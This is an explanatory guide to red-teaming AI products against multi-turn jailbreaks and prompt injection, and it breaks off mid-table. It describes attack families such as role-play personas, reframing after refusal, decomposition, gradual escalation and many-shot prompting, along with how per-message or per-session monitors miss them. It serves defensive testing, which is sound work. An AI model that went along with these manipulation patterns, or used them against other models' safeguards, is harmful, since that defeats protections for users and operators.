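# Red-Teaming for Iterative Jailbreaks: How Businesses Can Test and Train Against Multi-Stage Attacks

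## What an iterative jailbreak is and what a business has to test

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. In the best-known examples, someone sends a chatbot a single odd message and it complies when it should refuse. In an iterative jailbreak, the attacker reads each reply, works out what went wrong, and uses that to choose the next attempt, within one conversation or across several.

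Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Much of it still uses single-turn tests, which send one prompt and score one reply. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the bank Capital One, describes these tests as simple to build and well suited to applications that keep no memory of the conversation. But an assistant that answers follow-up questions has to keep the conversation history, which an attacker can also use.

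### The safeguards and how they fail

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, defines misuse safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. A deployed product usually has several. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. The business that builds on the model writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Access limits control who may use the system, how often and with which tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, describes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Finally, people or programs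 monitor the logs for abuse and act on it, for instance by closing an account.

Developers stack these layers to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

A jailbreak doesn't change the software or the trained model. The attacker only sends text, and each layer of defense can fail on that text for a different reason. The model's training may not have covered a similar situation. The system prompt is also text, which the model has to weigh against everything the user has written since. A classifier may have checked only the latest message. Monitoring may detect the attack a day late, after the attacker has the answer. Knowing that an attack got through is therefore of little use until the tester knows which layers it got through. The AI Security Institute accepts red-teaming of individual components as evidence,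 alongside red-teaming of the full set of safeguards.

No business should expect its system to resist every jailbreak. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports the Institute's finding that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, though the level of protection varied by company. A business can test how much effort a bypass takes and what the attacker gains from it.

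### An attacker who reads the replies

In a single-turn test the reply depends on one prompt and on whatever the system prompt contains. In a conversation it depends on everything so far. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, write this in two lines, which simplify to:

*r*ₜ ~ *V*( · | *q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁)

*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)}

Here *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t*, *r*ₜ is the reply, and *V* is the model under attack. *H* is the history, which starts with the system prompt and grows by one message and one reply each turn. The sign ~ means the model draws its reply from a range of possible ones, so it can refuse an input on one attempt and answer the same input on another.

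The attacker chooses each message based on the harmful goal, the conversation so far and a strategy, which the attacker can revise after each reply. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, scores the result of each turn and counts the attack as successful the first time the score reaches a threshold within the turn limit.

The model's own earlier replies are part of the input to its next one, so an attacker who gets a slightly too helpful answer at turn two can build on it at turn three. A fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce this attack, because the attacker writes the third message in response to the second reply. A tester therefore needs something that plays the attacker live. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of such attacks, uses one program to write the attacker's messages and another to rate, from 0 to 1, how fully the tested model's answer satisfies the harmful goal. The attack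 succeeds if an answer scores 0.8 and fails if none does within eight turns. The attacker may back up and retry at most twice.

Purpura and colleagues use "iterative" more narrowly, for attacks that rework one prompt over many attempts without building on the conversation. In the wider sense, both these attacks and those that do build on the conversation are iterative jailbreaks, because the attacker learns from failure in both.

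An iterative attacker seems to gain more from learning during the conversation than from simply sending more messages. Li and colleagues tried the same harmful requests on four models directly, with persistence, and with escalation. Persistence meant repeating the request after each refusal, slightly reworded, while escalation meant starting with safe, related topics and gradually moving to more sensitive ones. The persistent and escalating conversations were of comparable length. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, persistence 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%, and the other two models showed the same pattern, starting from higher direct success rates. All four models date from 2024 and the test used only one escalation method, so the numbers will not carry over to a current product. But the gap is wide enough that a tester who only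 resends refused requests should not claim to have tested for iterative attacks.

### A map with five dimensions

Plain repetition is still worth testing. It is the simplest of five dimensions along which these attacks vary.

| Dimension | What the attacker does | What a defender needs to read to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Tries the same goal again from a fresh start | Several attempts by the same user, side by side |
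| Turns within a conversation | Builds up context over many exchanges | The whole conversation |
| Combined techniques | Uses two or more methods in one attack | The whole conversation, with more than one attack pattern in mind |
| Steps through tools | Gets the system to search, run code or write files on the way to the goal | Tool calls and the files they leave, together with the chat |
| Separate sessions or accounts | Spreads the goal over conversations that have no visible link | Records joined across sessions and accounts |

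Repeating a jailbreak prompt works because the model's replies vary. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Published attacks combine techniques so often that Li and colleagues had to let their categories overlap. They also tested the parts of one combined attack, ActorAttack, an automated method that tries several framings of the same goal and leads the model through a chain of reasoning in each. Removing the reasoning chains cut its success substantially on all three models, while adding more framings helped less and less. Testers who find a combined attack that works can also test its parts separately, since the right fix depends on which part made the attack succeed.

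Tools matter because the harmful result may never appear in the chat. It can be assembled in a file or script from pieces that each looked routine. An attacker can also split a task over unlinked sessions and combine the answers elsewhere, and a monitor that checks each session separately may then find nothing suspicious in any of them. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes for a monitor: a single turn, a whole session, and several linked sessions. In a related method, the attacker runs several lines of attack towards one goal and applies lessons from one to another. Each line can still look ordinary by itself.

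The researchers tested only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementations of branching or session-splitting attacks that suited controlled tests. As a result, there is the least evidence about the attacks that are hardest to monitor. A business whose system does well in tests of long conversations still knows little about how it handles attacks split across several conversations.

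How many of the five dimensions a business has to test depends on the product. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours has no tool steps to test. An agent (a model that can take actions through software) with access to email and a code repository needs testing on all five.

### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco on 15 commercial models, compares five families of multi-turn attack: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing after refusal, decomposition and gradual escalation. Research on very long inputs adds a sixth family.

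In a role-play attack, the attacker gives the model a character or takes one on. Models learn to stay in character, and their refusal training may not carry over into the fiction. Purpura and colleagues describe versions that also grant the character special permissions. Typical signs are a persona defined mainly by being exempt from rules, and a story that becomes more technical as its plot thins out. Conley and Chang found that role-play had the highest average success rate of their five attack families.

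Misdirection through ambiguous context exploits a model's tendency to interpret unclear requests as innocent. The attacker keeps the request vague or frames it as something like research or fiction. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* mentions both frames. A tester can look for undefined key terms and for messages that a reviewer could not classify without the rest of the conversation.

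In reframing after refusal, the model declines a request, the attacker tries again with a new identity or purpose, and the model complies, usually without any way to check the new claim. It is easy to log when a refusal is followed by the same goal with a new justification. However, honest users also do this when a system has wrongly refused them, so blocking every retry would add to over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

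Decomposition splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which defeats any safeguard that only rates each part separately. The signs are a series of narrow questions about the same unusual subject with no stated purpose, or a request late in the conversation to combine earlier answers. That request won't appear if the attacker combines the answers outside the chat.

Gradual escalation, which researchers often call Crescendo after one well-known version, begins with an innocuous request and asks for a little more each time. *PsychoPass* explains that a filter that scores each message in isolation misses this, because the harmful request looks like a natural continuation by the time it arrives. Something similar may happen inside the model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads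 a model's internal activity, and found that the model's own earlier replies can push its representation of the conversation in a benign direction. The signs of gradual escalation are a topic that stays the same while the questions grow more specific, and messages that keep building on the last reply. A student's questions follow the same pattern, so one conversation with these signs is weak evidence of an attack.

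The remaining family, called many-shot jailbreaking, fills a long context with examples of an assistant complying with bad requests. Language models pick up patterns from their context, so a long run of these examples can outweigh the training to refuse. Signs of the attack include unusual length and repetitive dialogue inside a single message. Li and colleagues leave single prompts with invented dialogues out of their survey of multi-turn attacks, and a business that tested only live conversations would also miss them.

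### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In all these families the user is the attacker, but in prompt injection the hostile instructions arrive in outside content, such as a web page the assistant reads, a document in the company's knowledge base, or an incoming email. The user may be innocent, and may be the victim.

The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. Purpura and colleagues call it "indirect" when it arrives through outside content, while Conley and Chang use a taxonomy that classes some of what users type as "direct prompt injection". A business reading a vendor's test report should check which kind the vendor means.

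Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different tests. To test for a jailbreak, the tester acts as the user and tries to get something forbidden. To test for prompt injection, the tester plants instructions in a document and then asks an ordinary question that leads the system to open it. The system fails if it follows the planted instructions. Better refusals may not help much against prompt injection, because the planted instruction can be something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, that would be fine if the user had asked for it. It helps more to limit which sources the system may take instructions from and what its tools let it do.

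### What the developer can change and what the buyer can

Conley and Chang tested base models, without the system prompts, content filters and custom software that surround a model in a product. Their rates help a buyer choose between models, but they do not describe the system the buyer's customers will use.

| Safeguard | Model developer | Business that buys access |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Tests each release by attack family and retrains on what worked | Compares models before buying and reports successful attacks to the vendor |
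| System prompt | Trains the model to follow it and documents the limits | Writes, tests and revises it |
| Classifiers | Trains and updates them | Switches on those on offer and adds its own for its own rules |
| Access limits | Vets customers for risky capabilities | Sets logins, rate limits and tool permissions |
| Monitoring | Looks for abuse across its customers | Links sessions and accounts inside its own product |

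A business that runs and retrains an open model itself takes on much of the developer's column too.

A business that buys a model can do more to defend it than it might seem. Configuration alone can make a large difference. Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about half as often with reasoning mode switched on. RAND, a policy research organisation, lists controls for AI systems in use in *Baseline Security Controls*, including hardened interfaces, network isolation, sandboxing and the detection of unsafe outputs. OWASP, a software-security community, notes in *Input threats* that monitoring is sometimes the responsibility of the deployer or the platform. That makes sense for iterative attacks, since the business may be the only party that knows two sessions came from the same customer.

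A business can ask the vendor about the parts of a system it cannot change. Conley and Chang suggest that buyers either require vendors to disclose both single-turn and multi-turn rates or commission independent multi-turn tests before approving a deployment.

The buyer also has to decide what counts as harm in its own product, which no vendor can do for it. The AI Security Institute advises developers to start by turning each line of policy into a requirement, so that "users are not allowed to do X" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing X". It also advises them to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. A buyer can do the same. An airline, for example, might require that its assistant never reveal another passenger's booking, no matter how the customer asks or how long the conversation runs.

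Skipping this step makes the later results inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts from a published test set that were supposed to breach OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The published score counts a model's answers to the two allowed prompts as failures, even though answering them breaks no rule.

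### Attack success rate and its units

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. Counting goals instead of attempts can change the rate several-fold.

Suppose a retailer tests its support assistant against five harmful goals. Testers run four conversations for each goal and send five prompts in each conversation, for a total of 20 conversations and 100 prompts. The judge marks six replies as harmful, spread across four conversations and three goals.

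| Unit | Successes | Total | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Conversation | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Harmful goal | 3 | 5 | 60% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate by goal comes closest to measuring whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds, and it tends to rise with every extra conversation the testers run. The rate by conversation is closer to one attacker's chance of success in one sitting. The rate by prompt is a poor measure of gradual escalation, because the harmless opening messages count as failed attacks and lower the rate.

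Published studies calculate attack success rate (ASR) over different units. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, reports one ASR over all attempted attacks and another over iterations, counting an iteration as successful if at least one of its attacks succeeded. Conley and Chang count prompts in their single-turn tests and attacks in their multi-turn tests. Their multi-turn conversations contain about 4.8 attacks each, so the multi-turn ASR is not the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that research papers often count goals rather than attacks, despite the metric's name, and differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one paper they examined, a new method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%, but the new method's score used the best of 392 responses per goal, while the rival's used only one response.

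The judge adds an error of its own. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to measure is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Take two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge that catches 90% of the successes on one of them and wrongly flags 30% of the failures will report 60%. If the same judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, it will report 46%. It is right 80% of the time on both, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge.

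*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that organisations differ in the attacker they assume, the number of attempts they allow, the judge they use and the way they report results. A business can compare its own results more easily because it can keep these choices the same from one test to the next and record them beside the attack success rate.

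## One-prompt tests compared with multi-turn tests: Scale AI in 2024 and Cisco in 2026

By the summer of 2024, researchers had published several defences that held automated one-prompt attacks to single-digit success rates. The data and evaluation company Scale AI had experienced testers attack such defences through multi-turn conversations. In August, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that these attacks had success rates above 70% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Almost two years later, Cisco ran one-prompt and multi-turn tests on 15 commercial models. Most did worse in the multi-turn test, but three did much better.

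### Scale AI's human testers

The four defences in the Scale AI study all ran on one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, interfere with the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The researchers added no classifiers or other filters.

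Most of the testers had already red-teamed at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They used a chat interface and could not see inside the model, but they could choose between three settings for how random its replies were.

For each of 240 harmful goals, one tester had 30 minutes. If that attempt succeeded only in part, a second tester started without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer then checked every attempt that a tester had rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester made a new attempt and a second reviewer checked the result. The team then used GPT-4o to classify the attacks that reviewers had approved, and counted only those it also classified as successful. These made up between 88% and 94% of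 the approved attacks, depending on the defence, so the published rates are somewhat lower than the reviewers alone would have given.

For comparison, the team ran six automated one-prompt attacks against the three defences it could run itself. It counted a goal as achieved if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
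| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (from its developers' own paper) |

The main result fits LAT and CYGNET best. Human testers achieved only about half the goals against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The CYGNET comparison is less exact than the others because the team took the automated figure from the developers' paper and may have used a different system prompt.

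These numbers don't measure how much the extra turns contributed, because the human and automated attacks also differed in other ways. The human attacks were written by people instead of software, up to three people worked on a goal, and they could vary the randomness setting. Some of the automated attacks had the advantage of access to the model's internals. Scale AI's Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison and suggest a follow-up that limits human testers to a single turn. They found that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers chose to work that way, and some of those attacks might also have succeeded as one long prompt.

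The study is stronger evidence that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate in automated tests can still fail against a skilled person with half an hour. The average successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

In a separate experiment, the team tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model that had undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove such knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the team dropped it and gave them 240 hours in total. They still succeeded less often than on HarmBench. A business with specialist risks, such as a drug company or a bank, probably needs specialists among its testers.

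The testers also complained about how the defended models handled ordinary questions. One reported that RR could produce gibberish after a general question about what doctors do, because the answer was bound to mention disease. HarmBench contains only harmful goals, so its attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of failure. Testers can catch it by holding ordinary conversations with the same system.

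Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material and the models' replies. Because the set includes no failed attempts, it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Li and colleagues offer the set on application, for research only and under a non-commercial licence, so a business should check the terms before using it in product testing.

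### Cisco's 15 closed models

The Scale AI study covered four experimental defences on one small model. In Cisco's May 2026 report, Conley and Chang tested models that businesses buy, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The total of 15 models counts xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.

Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The rates below cover the eight models whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

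| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
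| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The other six models had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%. They include the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, whose rates were about half that of the full GPT-5.4.

A buyer who ranked these models by the single-turn column would make some bad choices. Nova 2 Lite has the fourth-worst single-turn rate of the 15 and the best multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 looks nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often.

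The choice of model also mattered far more than the choice of attack family. Averaged over all the models, attack success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, a spread of about ten points. Within each of the five families, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 points. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did badly against all five families.

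Cisco's earlier test of eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, suggests that a business should not put most of its effort into role-play on the basis of those averages alone. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) gives the success rate for every model and family. Role-play was the least successful family against four of the eight models. Reframing after refusal was the most successful against Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT, and the least successful against the models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. A business should therefore test all five families on its own model before deciding which weakness to work on first.

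In the open-weight study, every model did worse in the multi-turn test, and the average attack success rate rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. Cisco describes this as a two- to tenfold increase, but the multi-turn rates in its table are 1.7 to 8.5 times the single-turn rates. In both reports, Cisco suggests that the gap reflects the developer's priorities and is wider for companies that emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. The evidence for this is thin, since Cisco inferred those priorities in the 2025 report largely from the companies' own technical documents.

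### The reasoning setting

The two Grok results come from the same model, prompts and test software. When reasoning was turned on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering, the multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, while the single-turn rate fell by only ten points. A business that compared the two settings using only single prompts would have missed most of the improvement.

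This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the report because so little else changed, but it covers only one model. The extra step might have helped the model detect where the conversation was heading, but Cisco does not establish whether that or something else explains the improvement. The setting also did not make Grok safe, since it still had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15.

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the model runs with reasoning off by default. A product team might also turn reasoning off to get faster or cheaper replies, without thinking of it as a safety decision. Businesses should therefore test the exact configuration that customers will use, and repeat the multi-turn tests whenever someone changes it. Conley and Chang also ask vendors to document how such settings affect safety, including the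 settings that control randomness and how closely the model follows its system prompt.

### How much of the gap comes from the extra turns

Cisco doesn't say that the two tests pursued the same harmful goals, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.4 becomes nine times easier to attack when the attacker can reply.

Cisco says in its post on the results that all the models faced the same prompt banks. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't match the single-turn goals with the multi-turn ones. Cisco also sorts the single prompts by manipulation technique and type of content, but the multi-turn attacks by attack family and a separate set of categories. It chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so the difficulty of each set depends on how Cisco put it together. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

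Amazon's Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single-turn ones. The single-turn set probably contained tricks to which these models were unusually weak, though it is also possible that longer conversations made them safer. Content filters outside the models might also have contributed. In a post introducing Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off. They don't name the providers, so it is unclear whether this applies to Nova.

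Studies that hold the attack goals fixed give better evidence on the effect of multiple turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presented an existing automated attack both as one prompt and as a conversation. The conversations succeeded slightly more often, 24.1% of the time compared with 21.0% for the single prompts.

But the averages hide larger differences between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Of those on GPT-3.5, none worked only as a conversation and a third worked only as a single prompt.

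*MultiBreak* (2026) found a larger effect. It compared conversations of up to six turns with single prompts that a separate program generated from the same harmful goals. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. This is best read as a high estimate, because those categories had the most room to rise, and when categories are chosen for their low scores on one test, some will almost certainly score higher on the next.

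The survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also used the same requests in both formats, and gradual escalation did far better than direct requests. The 2024 study may have found only a three-point difference because its attack already existed as a single prompt, so splitting it into several messages gave the attacker little new to work with. In gradual escalation, each message builds on the last reply. If this is right, a multi-turn test needs attacks that use the model's replies, which a business can't get by cutting its old test prompts into five pieces.

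In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues turn successful multi-turn attacks into single prompts that still work. So for some of these attacks, the attacker needs a conversation only during development.

Together, the matched studies support the view that conversations expose weaknesses that single prompts miss. They don't support a general multiplier, and a risk assessment should not cite the ninefold figure for GPT-5.4 as the effect of adding turns. A business can measure that effect on its own system by testing the same list of harmful goals with single prompts and with conversations, using the same configuration, judge and total number of messages for both. The single-prompt attacker would use each message for a fresh attempt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also holds the budget and the judge fixed to keep comparisons fair.

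### How precise the rates are

Cisco's 1,456 conversations come to about 97 per model. Each contained about 4.8 attacks, which gives roughly 466 attacks per model. The report calculates its margins of error with the usual formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *p* is the measured success rate and *n* is the number of trials. The formula assumes trials are independent, but Cisco counts each attack in its multi-turn tests as a separate trial. Attacks in the same conversation share a history, so one success can make the next more likely.

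A standard correction replaces *n* with a smaller effective number:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Cisco does not report ρ. At 0, Claude Opus 4.5 has 466 independent trials and a rate of 11.2%, plus or minus 2.9 points. At 1, each conversation counts only once, which leaves 97 trials and a margin of 6.3 points. The true margin lies somewhere between the two.

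The main findings hold even with the wider margin. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would lie between about 16% and 33%, still far above its single-turn rate. The effect of Grok's reasoning setting would be 45 points, plus or minus about 12. But the order of the eight safest models becomes doubtful, because their rates run from 7.89% to 16.20% and even the best and worst are not clearly different with the wider margin. A buyer choosing between two of them should look at price, features and its own test results before relying on a gap of three or four points.

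Results for individual attack families and categories are even less reliable. Each model faced 466 attacks across five families, an average of about 93 per family. Most categories have only five attacks per model, so one more success raises the rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang say the category results are suitable for deciding what to test next, but not for comparing models. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them, so any errors by the judge carry over into the rates.

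### Base models and a security vendor

Cisco's rates are for base models. A finished product may do much better, or it may do worse if its system prompt encourages the model to play a character or its tools give an attacker more to exploit. Chang told Help Net Security that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is a reasonable expectation, but the study did not test guardrails, so it does not show how much they help.

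Cisco also sells AI security products. It says in its post that the findings will inform one of them, AI Defense, and concludes that protection has to move outside the model, to runtime guardrails and monitoring. Cisco used its own testing product for the 2025 report, and one of the report's stated purposes was to show the value of professional AI security. These interests give Cisco a reason to prefer hard prompts and large headline gaps, both of which depend on the choice of prompts, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

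Outside checks on the results are limited. The 2025 team considered its overall single-turn attack success rate of 6.35% for GPT-OSS-20b roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time. Chang and colleagues also warn that repeating their tests may not give identical results. Press coverage of the 2026 report, such as SC Media's, repeats Cisco's figures without independently confirming them.

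A business can still use the report to draw up a shortlist. Before relying on rates from Cisco or any other vendor, the business can ask for the list of harmful goals, a sample of full conversations with the judge's decisions, and the results for the business's own configuration.

### Cisco's three release rules

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models. They are cheap to adopt, but each needs some adjustment.

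Their first rule is to publish the success rate for each attack family with every release, because the overall rate can stay level while one family gets worse and another improves. A vendor should also publish the number of attacks behind each rate, because a rate based on 20 attacks can vary widely by chance.

The second is a regression gate, which holds a release for review if it performs worse than the last one. It covers the three single-turn techniques and the three types of content with the highest attack success rates. In Cisco's data, the techniques were Imposter AI (37.50%), Soft Paraphrase (29.21%) and System Prompts (27.69%), and the types of content were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A rise of more than three percentage points in any of the six rates triggers the review.

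Cisco chose three points because the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate was 2.11 points. That margin is for the full set of 2,006 prompts, but the gate applies to much smaller groups. For a technique with 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin is about nine points, so a change of three points could easily be noise. The number of prompts a gate needs should be decided in the test plan.

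The gate has a more serious gap for anyone worried about iterative attacks, because all six of its measures come from the single-turn test. A new model version could become much easier to manipulate over a long conversation and still pass. A business that adopts the gate should add a limit for each multi-turn attack family.

The third rule sends a model to manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. It would have flagged eight of the 15 models, five because they did worse in the multi-turn test and three because they did better. A large gap is worth investigating because it means that one of the tests is missing something, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of safety. The rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, but would pass a model that failed 60% of both tests. The rule therefore only makes sense alongside a maximum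 for each rate.

SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) points out that the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act both call for adversarial testing without specifying how many turns to test. The article suggests that single-turn scores would not satisfy a strict reading of these rules. That seems too strong, since the rules don't mention turns, but a business subject to them would still do well to record which kinds of test it ran and why.

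### What single-turn tests are good for

Single-turn tests are still worth running despite their weaknesses. In Cisco's study, the Nova models failed far more single prompts than multi-turn attacks, so a business that tested only with conversations would have missed their biggest problem. The GPT-3.5 results from 2024 also support keeping single-turn tests. In Scale AI's HarmBench study, about 8% of the successful human attacks needed only one turn.

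Single prompts are much cheaper to run in large numbers. Cisco ran 2,006 per model, which gives Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn rate a margin of about 0.6 points, several times tighter than its multi-turn margin. Failures are also easier to diagnose because there is no earlier conversation to disentangle. If one technique keeps getting through, a developer can work on it and run the same prompts again. Single-turn tests are therefore well suited to every routine change, such as a new system prompt or model version. Multi-turn tests are better kept for before a release and after any change that might affect how the system handles a conversation.

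Teams can also use one-prompt tests to recheck weaknesses found in multi-turn tests. When a tester breaks the system in a long conversation, the team can try to condense the attack into a single prompt, as Ha and colleagues did, and add it to the routine set. If the single prompt doesn't work, the team can instead replay the conversation up to the last message and check the final reply. The replay covers only that one path, since a changed model might have answered differently at the second turn.

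Fixed prompts become less useful as tests over time. NIST describes models as increasingly robust to known static attacks and calls this a key challenge for benchmarking. A falling attack success rate on an old prompt set may mean that the developer trained on similar prompts, or just that the model is more capable. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues in which scores for resisting fixed attacks rose largely in step with general capability, while scores for resisting adaptive attacks were much less closely tied to it.

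The routine set therefore needs new attacks, and a business that uses several models can look for them on the most robust model, then replay them against the others. In a red-teaming competition that NIST helped analyse, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

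## How budgets, judges and repeated attempts change the score: MT-JailBench

Cisco tested all 15 models the same way, so its rates can at least be compared with each other. A buyer who collects figures from several vendors can't assume they are comparable. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark from UC Berkeley and partner institutions published in May 2026, the same attack on the same model scored 81.1% or 11.3%, depending on how many messages the attacker could send and which judges had to agree that the attack had succeeded.

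### Five attacks under common rules

The benchmark covers five published, automated multi-turn attacks. Crescendo, a well-known attack, escalates gradually. Foot-in-the-Door also escalates, relying on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started. Chain of Attack measures how close each reply comes to the harmful goal and uses that to decide whether to continue. ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people or things connected with it, and X-Teaming plans a set of personas and scenarios to work through.

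The original papers gave these attacks different budgets, judges and retry rules, so their published scores are weak evidence of which attack is stronger. The Berkeley team rebuilt each attack from five interchangeable parts. The strategy is the overall plan, prompt generation writes each message, and refinement rewrites a message that failed. Flow control determines whether to continue, retry, start again or stop, and the judge decides whether the attack has succeeded.

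The team ran all five attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. An attack's success rate is the share of those requests on which it succeeded. An open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote the attackers' messages. A more capable attacker model might well have scored higher, and the team describes the benchmark as a tool for controlled comparison, not an absolute measure of safety.

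The budgets limit the number of interactions, each consisting of a message to the tested model and its reply. Each retry counts as another interaction. The larger budget allowed up to 50 interactions and followed each method's original design, so ActorBreaker could start again with up to five plans and X-Teaming with up to ten. The smaller budget allowed up to 10 interactions, with three retries per turn and no restart. Both budgets limited the conversation to five turns, so describing each test only as "a five-turn attack" would omit the fivefold difference in how many messages the attacker could send.

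The team also scored each attack in two ways: with the judge that came with it, and with a stricter rule under which three judges all had to call the result a success. These are the rates for GPT-5:

| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Own judge, at most 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
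| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

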